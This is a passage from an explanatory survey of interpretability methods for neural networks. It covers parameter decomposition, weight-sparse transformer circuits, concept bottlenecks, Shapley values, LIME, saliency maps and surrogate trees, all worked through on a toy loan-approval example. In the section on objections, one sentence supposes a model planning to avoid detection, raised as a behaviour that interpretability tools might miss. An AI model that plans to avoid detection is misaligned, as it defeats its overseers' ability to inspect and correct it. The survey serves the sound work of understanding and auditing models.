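One experiment targeted CSS, the language that describes the layout of web pages, in the same four-layer model that the VPD researchers used. It took about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition and produced 1,638 pieces. A model made only of these pieces gave predictions fairly close to the original's on CSS (a KL divergence of about 0.6) but not on other programming languages or English (2 or more).

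They also decomposed a 12-layer model on two prompts, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which it completes with the standard abbreviations "np" and "pd". After they swapped the write directions of two pairs of pieces, the model completed each prompt with the other's abbreviation, while most of its other predictions hardly changed. Training had not optimized for this swap, and they tried no other pairs, so the result is stronger evidence than an ablation that the pieces perform their assigned roles. But short, memorised phrases are easy to edit, and Vigouroux and Sharkey expect general knowledge to be harder. If the model has several mechanisms for the same task, the method may also miss some, because the pieces can reproduce the answer with only one.

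### Sparse factors

A rank-one piece can read from every input of a matrix and write to every output. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, limit these connections instead. They approximate $W$ by a product $AB$ in which most entries of both matrices are zero, choosing $A$ and $B$ to minimise the average of

$$\lVert hW - hAB \rVert^2$$

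over a sample of activations $h$, subject to a limit on the number of nonzero entries. Each column of $A$ and the matching row of $B$ form a rank-one piece with few connections. The method can even work from the weights alone, without any text.

When Yan and colleagues replaced one matrix at a time, the sparse factors were as accurate as transcoders and other trained methods while using less than 1% of the data. The resulting circuits usually needed fewer connections to reproduce a behaviour, including in a model with 27 billion parameters. The original version of VPD wasn't accurate enough in these tests to compare circuits fairly, so Yan and colleagues used a variant trained to match the output of the replaced matrix.

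The method doesn't require the pieces to be important on only a few inputs, or other pieces to be removable in any combination. Few connections help a reader only if the connected units mean something. In the mixed loan network, a piece whose only connection is from $r_1'$ still mixes problems with guarantors.

### Objections to the method

Critics have asked whether VPD can find computations that a model uses on most tokens, since it favours pieces that are rarely important. The computations that matter most for safety, such as planning to avoid detection, might be active much of the time. The developers cite the previous-token pair as a counterexample, since it is important on almost every token. They admit that VPD would have trouble separating many always-active circuits in one layer. Separating two very common circuits would in theory lower the training loss, but they don't know whether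 VPD can currently do it.

The decomposition also depends on its random starting point. Vigouroux and Sharkey report that the best-matching pieces from two full decompositions of the same model, started differently, have an average cosine similarity of only about 0.5. Their targeted decompositions agreed more closely, especially on what the pieces read from their input. The variation between runs resembles the problem of having many near-optimal trees.

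### How a piece differs from a branch

In the loan tree, the path to a leaf defines exactly which applicants reach it, and no other leaf affects their decision. In VPD, a separate network predicts when a piece matters, and researchers infer what the piece means from examples, so both the prediction and the interpretation can be wrong. Researchers can't read the meaning directly from the weights, because even a piece of an attention matrix in the four-layer model contains 1,536 numbers.

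About 205 pieces contribute together at each token, and their effects pass through nonlinear functions that the decomposition doesn't explain. The graphs in the VPD paper show how strongly one piece influences another on a given prompt, but nobody could calculate the model's output from the graphs alone.

The difference affects how we check an edit. If the lender changes leaf 3 of the loan tree to "approve", we can see from the tree that only one of the eight decisions changes. Halving the write direction of the guarantor piece also changes one decision, since the lender now refuses an applicant with both problems and a guarantor. But to find this out, we have to follow the change through the rest of the network for each kind of applicant. A language model has too many possible inputs for that, so researchers can only measure side effects on a sample of text.

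## Training neural networks to have readable structure

Parameter decomposition starts from a finished network. Researchers can also change the training so that people can read the resulting network more directly. In November 2025, a team at OpenAI tried this by forcing most of a language model's weights to be zero.

The two loan networks show why this might help. They make the same decisions, but the readable one has five nonzero weights and the one with mixed units has eight. If training allowed at most five nonzero weights, it could not produce the mixed version.

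### Keeping only the largest weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code. After every training step, their algorithm keeps the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. A zeroed weight can become nonzero again if a later step makes it large enough. The number of weights kept usually falls gradually over the first half of training, and in the sparsest models about one in 1,000 remains. The algorithm also mildly limits activations, leaving about a quarter of them nonzero.

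According to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), forcing most of a network's weights to zero leaves each unit with a few dozen connections instead of thousands. Spreading one concept over many units would use up scarce weights, so this tends not to happen in training. In *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao adds that if we treat the units as the features, this method guarantees that few of them interact and that no interference weights connect them.

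Making a model sparser makes it easier to interpret but worse at predicting code. Gao and colleagues improved both interpretability and prediction by widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same, because each unit then has fewer connections.

### Finding the circuit for one task

To measure interpretability, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two possible next tokens. In one task, it has to close quoted text with a single or double quotation mark. In another, it has to remember whether a variable holds a set or a piece of text, because Python uses different commands to add to each.

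For each task, the researchers searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it. The nodes of a circuit are single units, single channels inside attention heads, and the points where a layer reads or writes one entry of the residual stream. The edges are the nonzero weights between nodes. A pruning algorithm learns which nodes to keep by minimising the loss on the task plus a penalty for each node kept. It fixes the nodes it removes at their average activation over the training text. The target was a loss of 0.15, equivalent to giving the right token a probability of about 86%.

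The researchers compared a sparse model with a dense one (a model with no limit on its weights) that was about equally good at predicting code. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller on average. When they removed only a circuit from the sparse model, the model did much worse on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

### The circuit that closes quotation marks

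The circuit for closing quoted text has 12 nodes and nine edges. Suppose the model has read `print("hello` and must choose the closing mark.

1. In the first layer, one unit detects opening quotation marks of either kind. A second unit is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the first unit's activation as its key. The current position therefore attends to the opening mark and ignores "hello".
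3. The head copies the second unit's activation from the opening mark to the current position. Here it is positive, so the model predicts a double mark.

A person can check each step of this circuit, much as they could follow a path through a tree. Its two units and two attention channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. Some nodes have the same meaning throughout the training text, but others also respond to different things elsewhere.

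### A failure predicted from a circuit

Another task is to close a Python list with one bracket or two, depending on whether it is inside another list. The model's circuit first detects opening brackets. An attention head then averages the detector's activation over all the tokens so far and stores the result as the list's depth. A second head predicts two closing brackets if the depth is above a threshold.

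The average depends on the length of the list as well as the number of opening brackets. Suppose the detector is 1 on each opening bracket and 0 on every other token. The average is 0.1 for a flat list with one opening bracket in ten tokens, and 0.2 for a nested list with two in ten. If the nested list grows to 20 tokens without another opening bracket, its average falls to 0.1, the same as for the flat list. We would then expect the model to close the nested list with only one bracket, when it needs two.

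Gao and colleagues found that the full model made this mistake on long nested lists. The error varied with the activation that stores the depth. They also made the model close a flat list with two brackets by placing a comment with unmatched opening brackets before the list. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists.

The researchers used the circuit to predict errors on inputs unlike those they had extracted it from, which is better evidence that they understood the model than finding a small circuit alone. The circuit also gives developers a specific cause of those errors to work on, which is that the model measures depth with an average instead of a count.

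### Labour and computing cost

The researchers chose three circuits because they looked simple, and worked through them by hand. Each took one researcher about a day, including time spent removing unnecessary nodes that the pruning algorithm had missed. They only partly understand the third circuit, which tracks a variable's type. The main channels of the bracket circuit have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the parts left out of the simplified description have another 1,217. The researchers doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without already knowing which task to look for.

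Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Graphics chips are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros break up those blocks. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the circuits for multiplying blocks can do about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the other circuits. Better software could narrow the gap, but Gao and colleagues argue that sparse models of this kind can never be as efficient as dense ones.

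OpenAI's researchers had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Barez and colleagues still list this as a challenge. OpenAI acknowledges that large parts of the computation remain uninterpreted even in the small models.

### Bridges to dense models

Since frontier models are too expensive to train this way, Gao and colleagues tried using a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model together with *bridges*, which translate between the two models' activations before each attention layer and each layer of ordinary units. One part of the training loss penalizes translation errors. Other parts penalize poor predictions when either model receives the other's translated activations partway through.

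They then found a node in the sparse model that distinguishes single from double quotation marks. They gave the dense model text that opened with a double mark and changed its activations in the way that the bridge linked to a single mark. The dense model became much more likely to close the text with a single mark. A similar change to a node that tracks whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. The researchers describe these results as preliminary, since they cover only two examples, both in a four-layer model.

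### Whether pruned circuits are faithful

*Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the main experiment on models trained on short stories. Sparse models usually had smaller circuits again, although the advantage was weaker on one of the three tasks. But the pruning algorithm could also find circuits for things the model doesn't do. In one test, a circuit of about 30 nodes continued sentences with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, with over 95% accuracy. The sensible version of the task, with "he" and "she", needed about ten nodes.

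Some circuits also failed to match the full model's behaviour. One task was to complete sentences such as "when Rita was at the store, Leo urged" with the pronoun that matches the first name. In the examples used for pruning, the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. Drori ran the pruning 100 times, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the circuits from those 77 runs almost always failed when both people had the same gender, although the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81.

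Drori set the removed nodes to zero, which gave smaller circuits, but suggests that setting them to their average values, as Gao and colleagues did, may be more faithful. Drori blames the pruning algorithm, not sparse training. Gao and colleagues accept that their ablations are an imperfect test. A commenter on Drori's post explained that removing many nodes at once lets the algorithm choose removals whose effects cancel out, and recommended testing random or deliberately damaging combinations, as adversarial parameter decomposition does. The bracket prediction is less open to this objection because the researchers checked it on the full model.

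Comparisons between circuits can also mislead. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained dense and sparse transformers to predict the next step of simple formal proofs. A dense model and one with 75% of its weights equal to zero appeared to use many of the same attention heads. But many heads had tied scores, and the overlap fell sharply when the researchers broke the ties at random.

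### Zeros added after training

Removing weights from a trained network takes much less computation than sparse training. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, removed 70% or 90% of the weights of a trained image network, then in most cases trained it further to recover accuracy. The remaining weights formed more clearly separated groups, but the circuits for recognising particular classes, such as alligators, did not have fewer nodes. These circuits contained about 15% of the nodes in the original network, and 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points more in the networks pruned by the main method.

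These circuits did have far fewer weights, but only because the whole network did. Gao and colleagues counted edges and studied language models, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Still, Zhang's result is a reason not to judge how simple a network's decisions are by the number of zeros in its matrices.

### Testing single weights

A circuit describes what a weight does in one task, but the weight may do something else on other inputs. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) therefore examines whether a short description can cover one weight's effects on all kinds of text.

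Researchers set a single weight to zero and found the places in the text where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote up to 100 candidate descriptions of those places, each as a short Python function. For example, one weight matters when the current token is "import" or "from".

To test a description $f$, they ablated the weight everywhere except where $f$ applies, and then everywhere except where it doesn't. If $L_0$ is the original loss, $L_\varnothing$ the loss with the weight ablated everywhere, and $L_f$ and $L_{\neg f}$ the losses in these two tests, then

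$$\text{recovery} = \frac{L_\varnothing - L_f}{L_\varnothing - L_0}, \qquad \text{inverse} = \frac{L_\varnothing - L_{\neg f}}{L_\varnothing - L_0}$$

$$\text{score} = \min(\text{recovery},\ 1 - \text{inverse})$$

Suppose ablating a weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.0010. Restoring it only where the description applies reduces the increase to 0.0001, so recovery is 0.9. Restoring it only where the description doesn't apply leaves an increase of 0.0009, so inverse is 0.1 and the score is 0.9. A weight passes if its score is at least 0.75 and its description applies to no more than half of the text. Without this limit, the description "every token" would get a perfect score for any weight.

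The paper reports three pass rates for samples of nonzero weights from the layers of ordinary units. The first is measured on the text the language model used to write the descriptions, and the second on new text. The third, the *robust* rate, counts a weight only if its average score on ten further samples of text passes and is reliably higher than an uninterpretable weight would get.

| Model | Same text | New text | Robust |
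|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse code model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse story model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense story model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense model | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The robust rates are the best to quote, because much of the dense models' apparent success disappears with more text. The paper's conference abstract, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives the rates on new text, which are 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones. The full paper's abstract gives 12–31% for sparse models, which doesn't match any of the three columns.

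Drori's two models are the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and training text. Sparse training raised the robust rate from 1.5% to 9.6% in that comparison. The exact percentages depend on the method. Using a different language model to write the descriptions changed the pass rate by up to about 30 percentage points, but the order of the four models stayed the same.

Most nonzero weights in the sparse models still failed, though some may have failed only because the descriptions were too limited. One weight in the quotation-mark circuit scored −0.98 when its description could refer only to the current token, and 0.83 when it could also refer to the previous eight tokens. The weights that most affect the loss passed more often, at a robust rate of about a quarter in the sparse models.

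The descriptions cover when a weight matters but not what it does in those cases. In a tree, we can also see from the test "has a guarantor" which branch comes next.

### Few active units

Developers can limit the number of active units instead of the number of weights. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories. Each layer has 8,192 ordinary units, and the model keeps only the eight largest activations at each token.

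To test the sparse model's units, Korznikov and colleagues asked a language model to describe what activates each one and use that description to predict whether the unit would be active on new examples. The predictions were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for a dense model with the same loss and 50% for guessing. The sparse model needed eight times as many units per layer as the dense one. When they trained a smaller dense layer to imitate one of the sparse layers, each dense unit mixed about 150 sparse units.

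This method makes units, but not individual weights, easier to label. Each unit still takes input from all 256 entries of the residual stream, so researchers infer its meaning from the inputs that activate it, as they do with sparse autoencoder features.

### Concept bottleneck models

A *concept bottleneck model* first predicts a set of named concepts and then uses only those concepts to predict the answer. A lender could train a network to read scanned applications and estimate whether each applicant has missed a payment, has high debt and has a guarantor. The lender would then apply the loan rule to these estimates. People can read the rule, but the network that turns the scan into concepts remains opaque. A clerk who sees that the network overlooked a guarantor can correct that value and get a new decision.

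The concepts may also carry information that their names don't suggest, which researchers call *leakage*. Suppose the network's estimate for "guarantor" is 0.9 for everyone who has one. For everyone else, it is 0.2 if the right decision is refusal and 0.1 if it is approval. If we count any estimate above 0.5 as a yes, the network is always right about who has a guarantor. But a second step trained on the exact estimates could make every decision from this one number, without using payment history or debt.

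*Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) measures this kind of leakage as

$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat c;\, y) - I(c;\, y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

where $c$ is the true concept, $\hat c$ is the network's estimate and $y$ is the answer. $H(y)$ is the uncertainty about the answer, and $I$ is how much of that uncertainty a variable removes. If the eight loan cases are equally likely, the uncertainty is 0.95 bits. Knowing whether there is a guarantor removes 0.55 bits, while the network's estimate removes all 0.95, so the leakage is about 0.43.

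*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that accurate concept predictions don't guarantee an effective bottleneck. Information can leak between concepts, or bypass them if the input reaches the final step by another route.

*Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured leakage in four designs, training each one once. The average leakage about the answer was 0.052 for the basic concept bottleneck and 0.098 and 0.108 for two variants. The fourth design, ECBM, scored 0.002 because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts. A low score is reassuring only if the answer depends on the concepts.

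Leakage can also make accuracy figures misleading. If the chosen concepts leave out something relevant, such as income, a strict bottleneck has to make some mistakes. A model with leakage can avoid them by encoding income in its estimate for another concept, but the readable step then no longer explains its decisions.

### Prototype networks

A *prototype network* classifies an input by comparing it with stored examples, or prototypes. An image network might compare parts of a new photograph with parts of training photographs and calculate a score for each class:

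$$s = \sum_j w_j \cdot \text{similarity}(z,\, p_j)$$

Here $z$ is the network's representation of the new image, $p_j$ is a prototype and $w_j$ is its weight for that class. People can look at the matching examples and see how much each one added to the score, but the representations remain opaque. If the network matches two photographs of birds, for instance, we can't tell whether the match depends on the beak, the colour or the branch behind the bird.

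A prototype can therefore carry unintended information, much as a concept can, but it has no name to check that information against. Some prototype-based image networks are as accurate as unconstrained ones, but that doesn't show that people understand the matches correctly.

### Bilinear layers

In a *bilinear layer*, each unit multiplies two weighted sums of the inputs instead of passing one sum through a function such as ReLU. One such unit is enough for the loan rule:

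$$h = (1 - \text{guarantor}) \times (\text{missed} + \text{debt})$$

The value is 0 for anyone with a guarantor and otherwise equals the number of problems, so the lender refuses anyone whose $h$ is at least 0.5. Multiplying out the brackets gives

$$h = \text{missed} + \text{debt} - \text{guarantor} \times \text{missed} - \text{guarantor} \times \text{debt}$$

Each problem adds one point, and a guarantor cancels it. This formula holds for every applicant, whereas an input's effect on a ReLU unit depends on whether the unit is active. We can therefore work out from the weights alone how each pair of inputs affects the output. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim cite 2024 work in which Pearce and colleagues analysed such layers through their weight matrices.

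The formulas quickly become too long to read. With 1,000 inputs, each output can depend on about 500,000 pairs and squares of inputs. Stacking a second bilinear layer on the first gives terms that multiply up to four inputs. Also, the inputs to a middle layer are activations of earlier units, so knowing exactly how two of them interact doesn't tell us what either one represents.

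## Post hoc explanations: attribution scores and surrogate trees

Developers train most networks only for accuracy, without sparse weights, named concepts or any other readable structure. People who want reasons for such a network's decisions usually use post hoc explanations, such as attribution scores for each input or surrogate models.

### Fitting a simple model around one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which works with any classifier. LIME makes many altered copies of an input, runs the model on each, and fits a simple model to the results. For text, it removes words. For images, it greys out patches of similar pixels. It chooses the simple model $g$ that minimises

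$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

Here $f$ is the original model, $z$ is an altered copy of the input $x$, and $z'$ records which words or patches of $x$ remain in $z$. The weight $\pi_x(z)$ falls as the distance $D$ between $x$ and $z$ grows, and $\Omega$ penalizes the complexity of $g$. Ribeiro and colleagues used a weighted sum for $g$, limited the number of words or patches in it, and took its weights as the explanation.

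Suppose LIME explains the refusal of the applicant with a missed payment, low debt and no guarantor. It counts refusal as 1 and approval as 0, and can switch any of the three facts to its opposite. If all eight possible cases count equally, the best fit gives 0.25 to the missed payment, −0.25 to the low debt and 0.75 to the lack of a guarantor. If $\sigma$ is so small that only this applicant and the three cases that differ from hers by one fact matter, the scores become 1, 0 and 1. Both fits are correct for their own neighbourhoods, but low debt counts in her favour in the first and makes no difference in the second. The user has to choose $\sigma$, and nothing in the model determines the right value.

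The scores can also vary between runs, because LIME draws its copies at random. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook this uncertainty. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) adds that a weighted sum can predict values that aren't probabilities. For example, the narrower fit above gives −1 to an applicant with a clean record, low debt and a guarantor.

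Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the model is highly nonlinear even close to the input, there may be no weighted sum that represents it faithfully. They suggest measuring how well $g$ fits the altered copies and showing users the result.

### Dividing a decision among its inputs

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's earnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, use them to divide the difference between a model's output on one case and its average output. The value for input $i$ is

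$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where $F$ is the set of all $M$ inputs, and $v(S)$ is the average output when we fix the inputs in $S$ at this case's values and let the others vary. We can get the same result by learning the facts one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging how much each fact changes the expected output.

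Suppose the three inputs are independent and each is equally likely to be yes or no. Before we know any of the refused applicant's inputs, the probability of refusal is 3/8.

| Order in which we learn the facts | Missed payment | Low debt | No guarantor |
|---|---|---|---|
| payment, debt, guarantor | 1/8 | 0 | 1/2 |
| payment, guarantor, debt | 1/8 | 0 | 1/2 |
| debt, payment, guarantor | 1/4 | −1/8 | 1/2 |
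| debt, guarantor, payment | 1/2 | −1/8 | 1/4 |
| guarantor, payment, debt | 1/4 | 0 | 3/8 |
| guarantor, debt, payment | 1/2 | −1/4 | 3/8 |
| **Average** | **7/24** | **−2/24** | **10/24** |

In the last of the six orders, learning that she has no guarantor raises the probability of refusal from 3/8 to 3/4. Her low debt then lowers it to 1/2, and her missed payment raises it to 1. The three averages add up to 15/24, or 5/8, the difference between the final probability of 1 and the initial 3/8.

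Lundberg and Lee prove that only one way of explaining an output as a sum of scores has three desirable properties. The scores add up to the output, a missing input gets zero, and an input's score never falls when a change to the model increases its contribution whichever other inputs are present. They also show that LIME produces these scores, called Shapley values, if it weights its perturbed copies of the input in a particular way.

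The proof takes $v$ as given, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the choice of $v$ matters. Suppose we compare the refused applicant with one reference applicant, who has a clean record, low debt and a guarantor, instead of averaging over all eight cases. The missed payment and the lack of a guarantor then get 1/2 each, and debt gets 0.

When inputs are correlated, we must also choose how to fill in unknown facts. Suppose the lender also records whether a guarantee form is on file. The form column always matches the guarantor column, but the model never uses the form column. If we fill in unknown facts from applicants who match the known ones, the form gets as much credit as the guarantor, because each determines the other. If we fill in every unknown fact independently, the form correctly gets no credit, but the calculation includes impossible applicants who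 have a form and no guarantor. Lundberg and Lee define their values the first way and offer the second as an approximation.

Shapley values depend only on a model's outputs. The loan tree, the readable network and the network with mixed units make the same decisions, so this applicant's scores are 7/24, −2/24 and 10/24 for all three. If the lender decides that she should have received the loan, these scores can't help a developer find which leaf or weight to change.

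Attribution scores are also a poor guide to what the applicant should do. The lack of a guarantor has a higher score than the missed payment, but correcting either one would reverse the decision. Low debt has a negative score, but high debt would leave her no worse off, since the lender refuses her either way.

### Gradients and saliency maps

For image networks, a common approach is to calculate the gradient $\partial f/\partial x_i$, the rate at which the output changes with pixel $i$. A *saliency map* shows the most influential pixels as bright spots. Several methods refine the gradient before drawing the map.

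In the readable loan network, $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(\text{missed} + \text{debt} - 2 \times \text{guarantor})$. For the refused applicant, the gradients are 1 for a missed payment, 1 for debt and −2 for a guarantor. The network with mixed units has the same gradients because it computes the same function. For an approved applicant with a missed payment, low debt and a guarantor, all three gradients are zero because small changes to the inputs leave the ReLU's output at zero, even though removing the guarantor would lead to refusal.

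*Integrated gradients* avoids this problem by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a reference input to the actual one, then multiplying by how much each input changed. On the path from the reference applicant above to the refused one, the ReLU is active only over the last third, so the missed payment gets 1/3 and the lack of a guarantor gets 2/3. With the same reference, the Shapley values for $h$ are both 1/2. Both calculations are correct, and each pair of scores adds up to the change in $h$.

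Even an accurate saliency map shows only where the influential pixels are. *Making decision trees accurate again* (Wan, Dunlap and colleagues, 2020) shows two photographs of water birds for which a network produced almost identical saliency maps. The network classified one bird as an eared grebe and the other as a horned grebe, and one classification was wrong. Both maps highlighted the bird, so neither helped explain the error.

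### Testing maps with random weights

A saliency map should depend on what the network has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo and colleagues, 2018) tested this in two ways. First, the researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, all at once, progressively through the layers, or in only one layer at a time, and compared the new maps with the originals. Second, they trained a network on shuffled labels and compared its maps with those of one trained on the correct labels.

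*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that only two of the methods fully passed the tests. For a picture of a handwritten zero, most methods produced very similar maps whether the network had learned from real or random labels. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) names guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM among the methods whose maps did not depend on the weights or training data. The similarity measures didn't always agree with what people saw, and sometimes distinguished between maps that looked alike.

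*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replies that the results of the random-weight test depend on the images. In a picture of a single digit on a plain background, most of the detail is in the digit, so even a random network may produce a map that highlights it. The researchers built images with two objects, such as a shape and a digit, and trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. Ordinary gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted the relevant object, and their maps looked different from a random network's.

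This is a good reason not to reject guided backpropagation based on the 2018 test alone. It doesn't show that the maps are right on ordinary photographs, where, as the researchers say, nobody knows the correct map.

### Disagreement between methods

Users often have several explanations and no way to choose between them. In interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of the data scientists said they had encountered conflicting explanations in their daily work. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) examines the methods themselves as a possible cause, testing on text classifiers whether six attribution methods favour particular words or positions in a sentence.

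*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead proposes training the model so that different explanation methods agree more closely about it. However, agreement between two methods doesn't make either of them correct. The researchers treat explanations as one of several ways to debug and validate a model, which is a modest and reasonable role.

Explanations may also depend on the type of model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared models on 24 datasets and found that those making identical predictions could have substantially different attributions. Attributions mostly agreed between models of the same type but often disagreed between models of different types, such as trees and linear models.

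The tree and two networks in the loan example have the same Shapley values because they agree on every possible applicant. Models that make the same decisions on a set of test cases may still give different probabilities for those cases or differ on other combinations of inputs. Either difference can change their Shapley values. Gradients can differ even between models that agree on all eight loan cases. For the refused applicant, the gradient for a guarantor is −2 in the ReLU network but −1 in the bilinear one, because they treat partial guarantees differently. An auditor who explains one model therefore can't assume that the explanation holds for another that performs equally well.

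### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) ask in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* whether scores can answer a practical question, such as whether a higher income would help an applicant. Their theorem covers methods with two properties. A *complete* method's scores add up to the difference between the model's output and the model's average output over some reference data. If a model adds up a separate effect for each input, a *linear* method scores each input from its own effect alone. Shapley values and integrated gradients have both properties.

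For example, suppose two lenders assess applicants using only $x$, their income relative to the average, which is spread evenly between −1 and 1. One lender's model is $f(x) = x$ and the other's is $f(x) = -x$. Both models output 0 for an applicant with average income, and both have an average output of 0, so a complete method gives her income a score of 0 in each. But a higher income would raise the first model's output and lower the second's.

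The researchers prove that this is a general problem. If the possible models include enough simple piecewise linear functions, and some of the reference data lie outside the neighbourhood of interest, then we can give an input any score by changing the model far from the case in question. The model's behaviour near that case stays the same. For any rule that uses the scores to choose between two descriptions of the local behaviour, the worst-case results satisfy

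$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

Sensitivity is how often the rule detects the behaviour when it is present, and specificity is how often the rule reports that the behaviour is absent when it is absent. For a coin toss, the two add up to 1.

A worst-case theorem doesn't show how often the methods fail on trained networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets. They trained ten networks on each dataset and chose 20 test cases. They checked whether the scores could predict which direction an input moved the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that input. To find the right answers, they varied one input at a time by up to 10% of its range and ran the network on the results.

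Shapley values and integrated gradients did about as well as random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, did much better than guessing on some of the tabular tasks. On images, every method was close to chance.

The researchers recommend querying the model directly. For the refused applicant, this means changing each of the three facts in turn and recording the new decisions. This takes longer with more inputs. They estimate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to test whether a model is sensitive to a ten-pixel watermark, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90%. The estimate assumes that the output can't change faster than the inputs.

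Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem has limits. The methods work for linear models, and gradients correctly describe very small changes. Shapley values also correctly describe how a case differs from the average, but people often use them to judge what would happen if an input changed. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival.

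*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that separate scores can fail even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated inputs, but that scores for groups of inputs can succeed. An applicant who differs from the reference applicant only in having a missed payment, or only in lacking a guarantor, isn't refused, but one who differs in both ways is. A single score for the pair would express this better than two scores of 1/2.

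More recent work has not settled how much this matters to users. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) notes that researchers have hardly tested whether more correct attributions improve people's understanding. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) accepts that post hoc methods can work but argues that ordinary training does nothing to ensure that they do. It adds that even a faithful explanation may be arbitrary, because many equally accurate models could have had different explanations.

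### Trees trained to imitate networks

A surrogate tree describes a network's behaviour on all inputs instead of one case. Craven and Shavlik's TREPAN, from the 1990s, is an early example. It grows a tree much as CART does, but uses the network's predictions as the labels. When few training examples reach a node, TREPAN generates more inputs and labels them with the network.

In 2017, Frosst and Hinton trained *soft* decision trees to imitate networks. Each test in a soft tree computes a weighted sum of the whole input and converts the result into a probability of going left or right. Each leaf stores a probability for every class. Since small changes in the weights produce small changes in the output, the tree can learn by the same methods as a network. It learns from the network's probabilities, which carry more information than the labels alone and may show, for example, that a badly written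 7 looks somewhat like a 1. But a test on hundreds of pixels is much harder to read than "has a guarantor".

The usual measure of a surrogate is *agreement*, the share of cases on which it gives the same answer as the network. The tree that tests only for a guarantor agrees with the loan network on 87.5% of cases, but for the one applicant it gets wrong, it would explain a refusal when the network had approved the loan. The full loan tree agrees on all eight cases, but it could still differ from the network on partial guarantees, as the two-feature transcoder did.

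Wan, Dunlap and colleagues (2021) report in *NBDT* that surrogate trees of this kind also had poor accuracy on standard photographs and did well only on small or simple datasets, such as handwritten digits.

### Neural-backed decision trees

Wan and colleagues instead replace only the network's last layer with a tree. The original layer has one row of weights for each class, and the network normally predicts the class whose row best matches the final activations.

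To build the tree, an algorithm repeatedly pairs the classes or groups with the most similar weights. Each leaf keeps the weights of its class, and each higher node gets the average of the weights of the leaves below it. At every node, the model compares the activations with the weights of each branch and converts the results into probabilities. It multiplies the probabilities along each path and chooses the leaf with the highest product. The researchers then train the network further so that it also does well at the higher nodes.

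| Dataset | Original network | Neural-backed tree |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 97.62% | 97.55% |
| CIFAR100 | 82.09% | 82.97% |
| TinyImageNet | 67.65% | 67.72% |
| ImageNet | 77.23% | 76.60% |

These figures are dated, since the original networks are from 2021 or earlier, but the comparison within each row is still informative. Replacing the last layer with this kind of tree barely reduced accuracy. But when the researchers built an ordinary decision tree on the final activations of a smaller network, accuracy on CIFAR100 fell from 75.92% to 64.45%.

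Part of the improvement comes from not committing to a branch. Suppose the top node gives "vehicle" a probability of 0.52 and "animal" 0.48. Among vehicles, "car" and "plane" get 0.5 each, while among animals "cat" gets 0.95. An ordinary tree would follow the vehicle branch and could not answer "cat". The neural-backed tree gives "cat" 0.46 and each vehicle 0.26, so it chooses "cat". The path to "cat" is an incomplete explanation because the choice also depended on the probabilities of the other paths.

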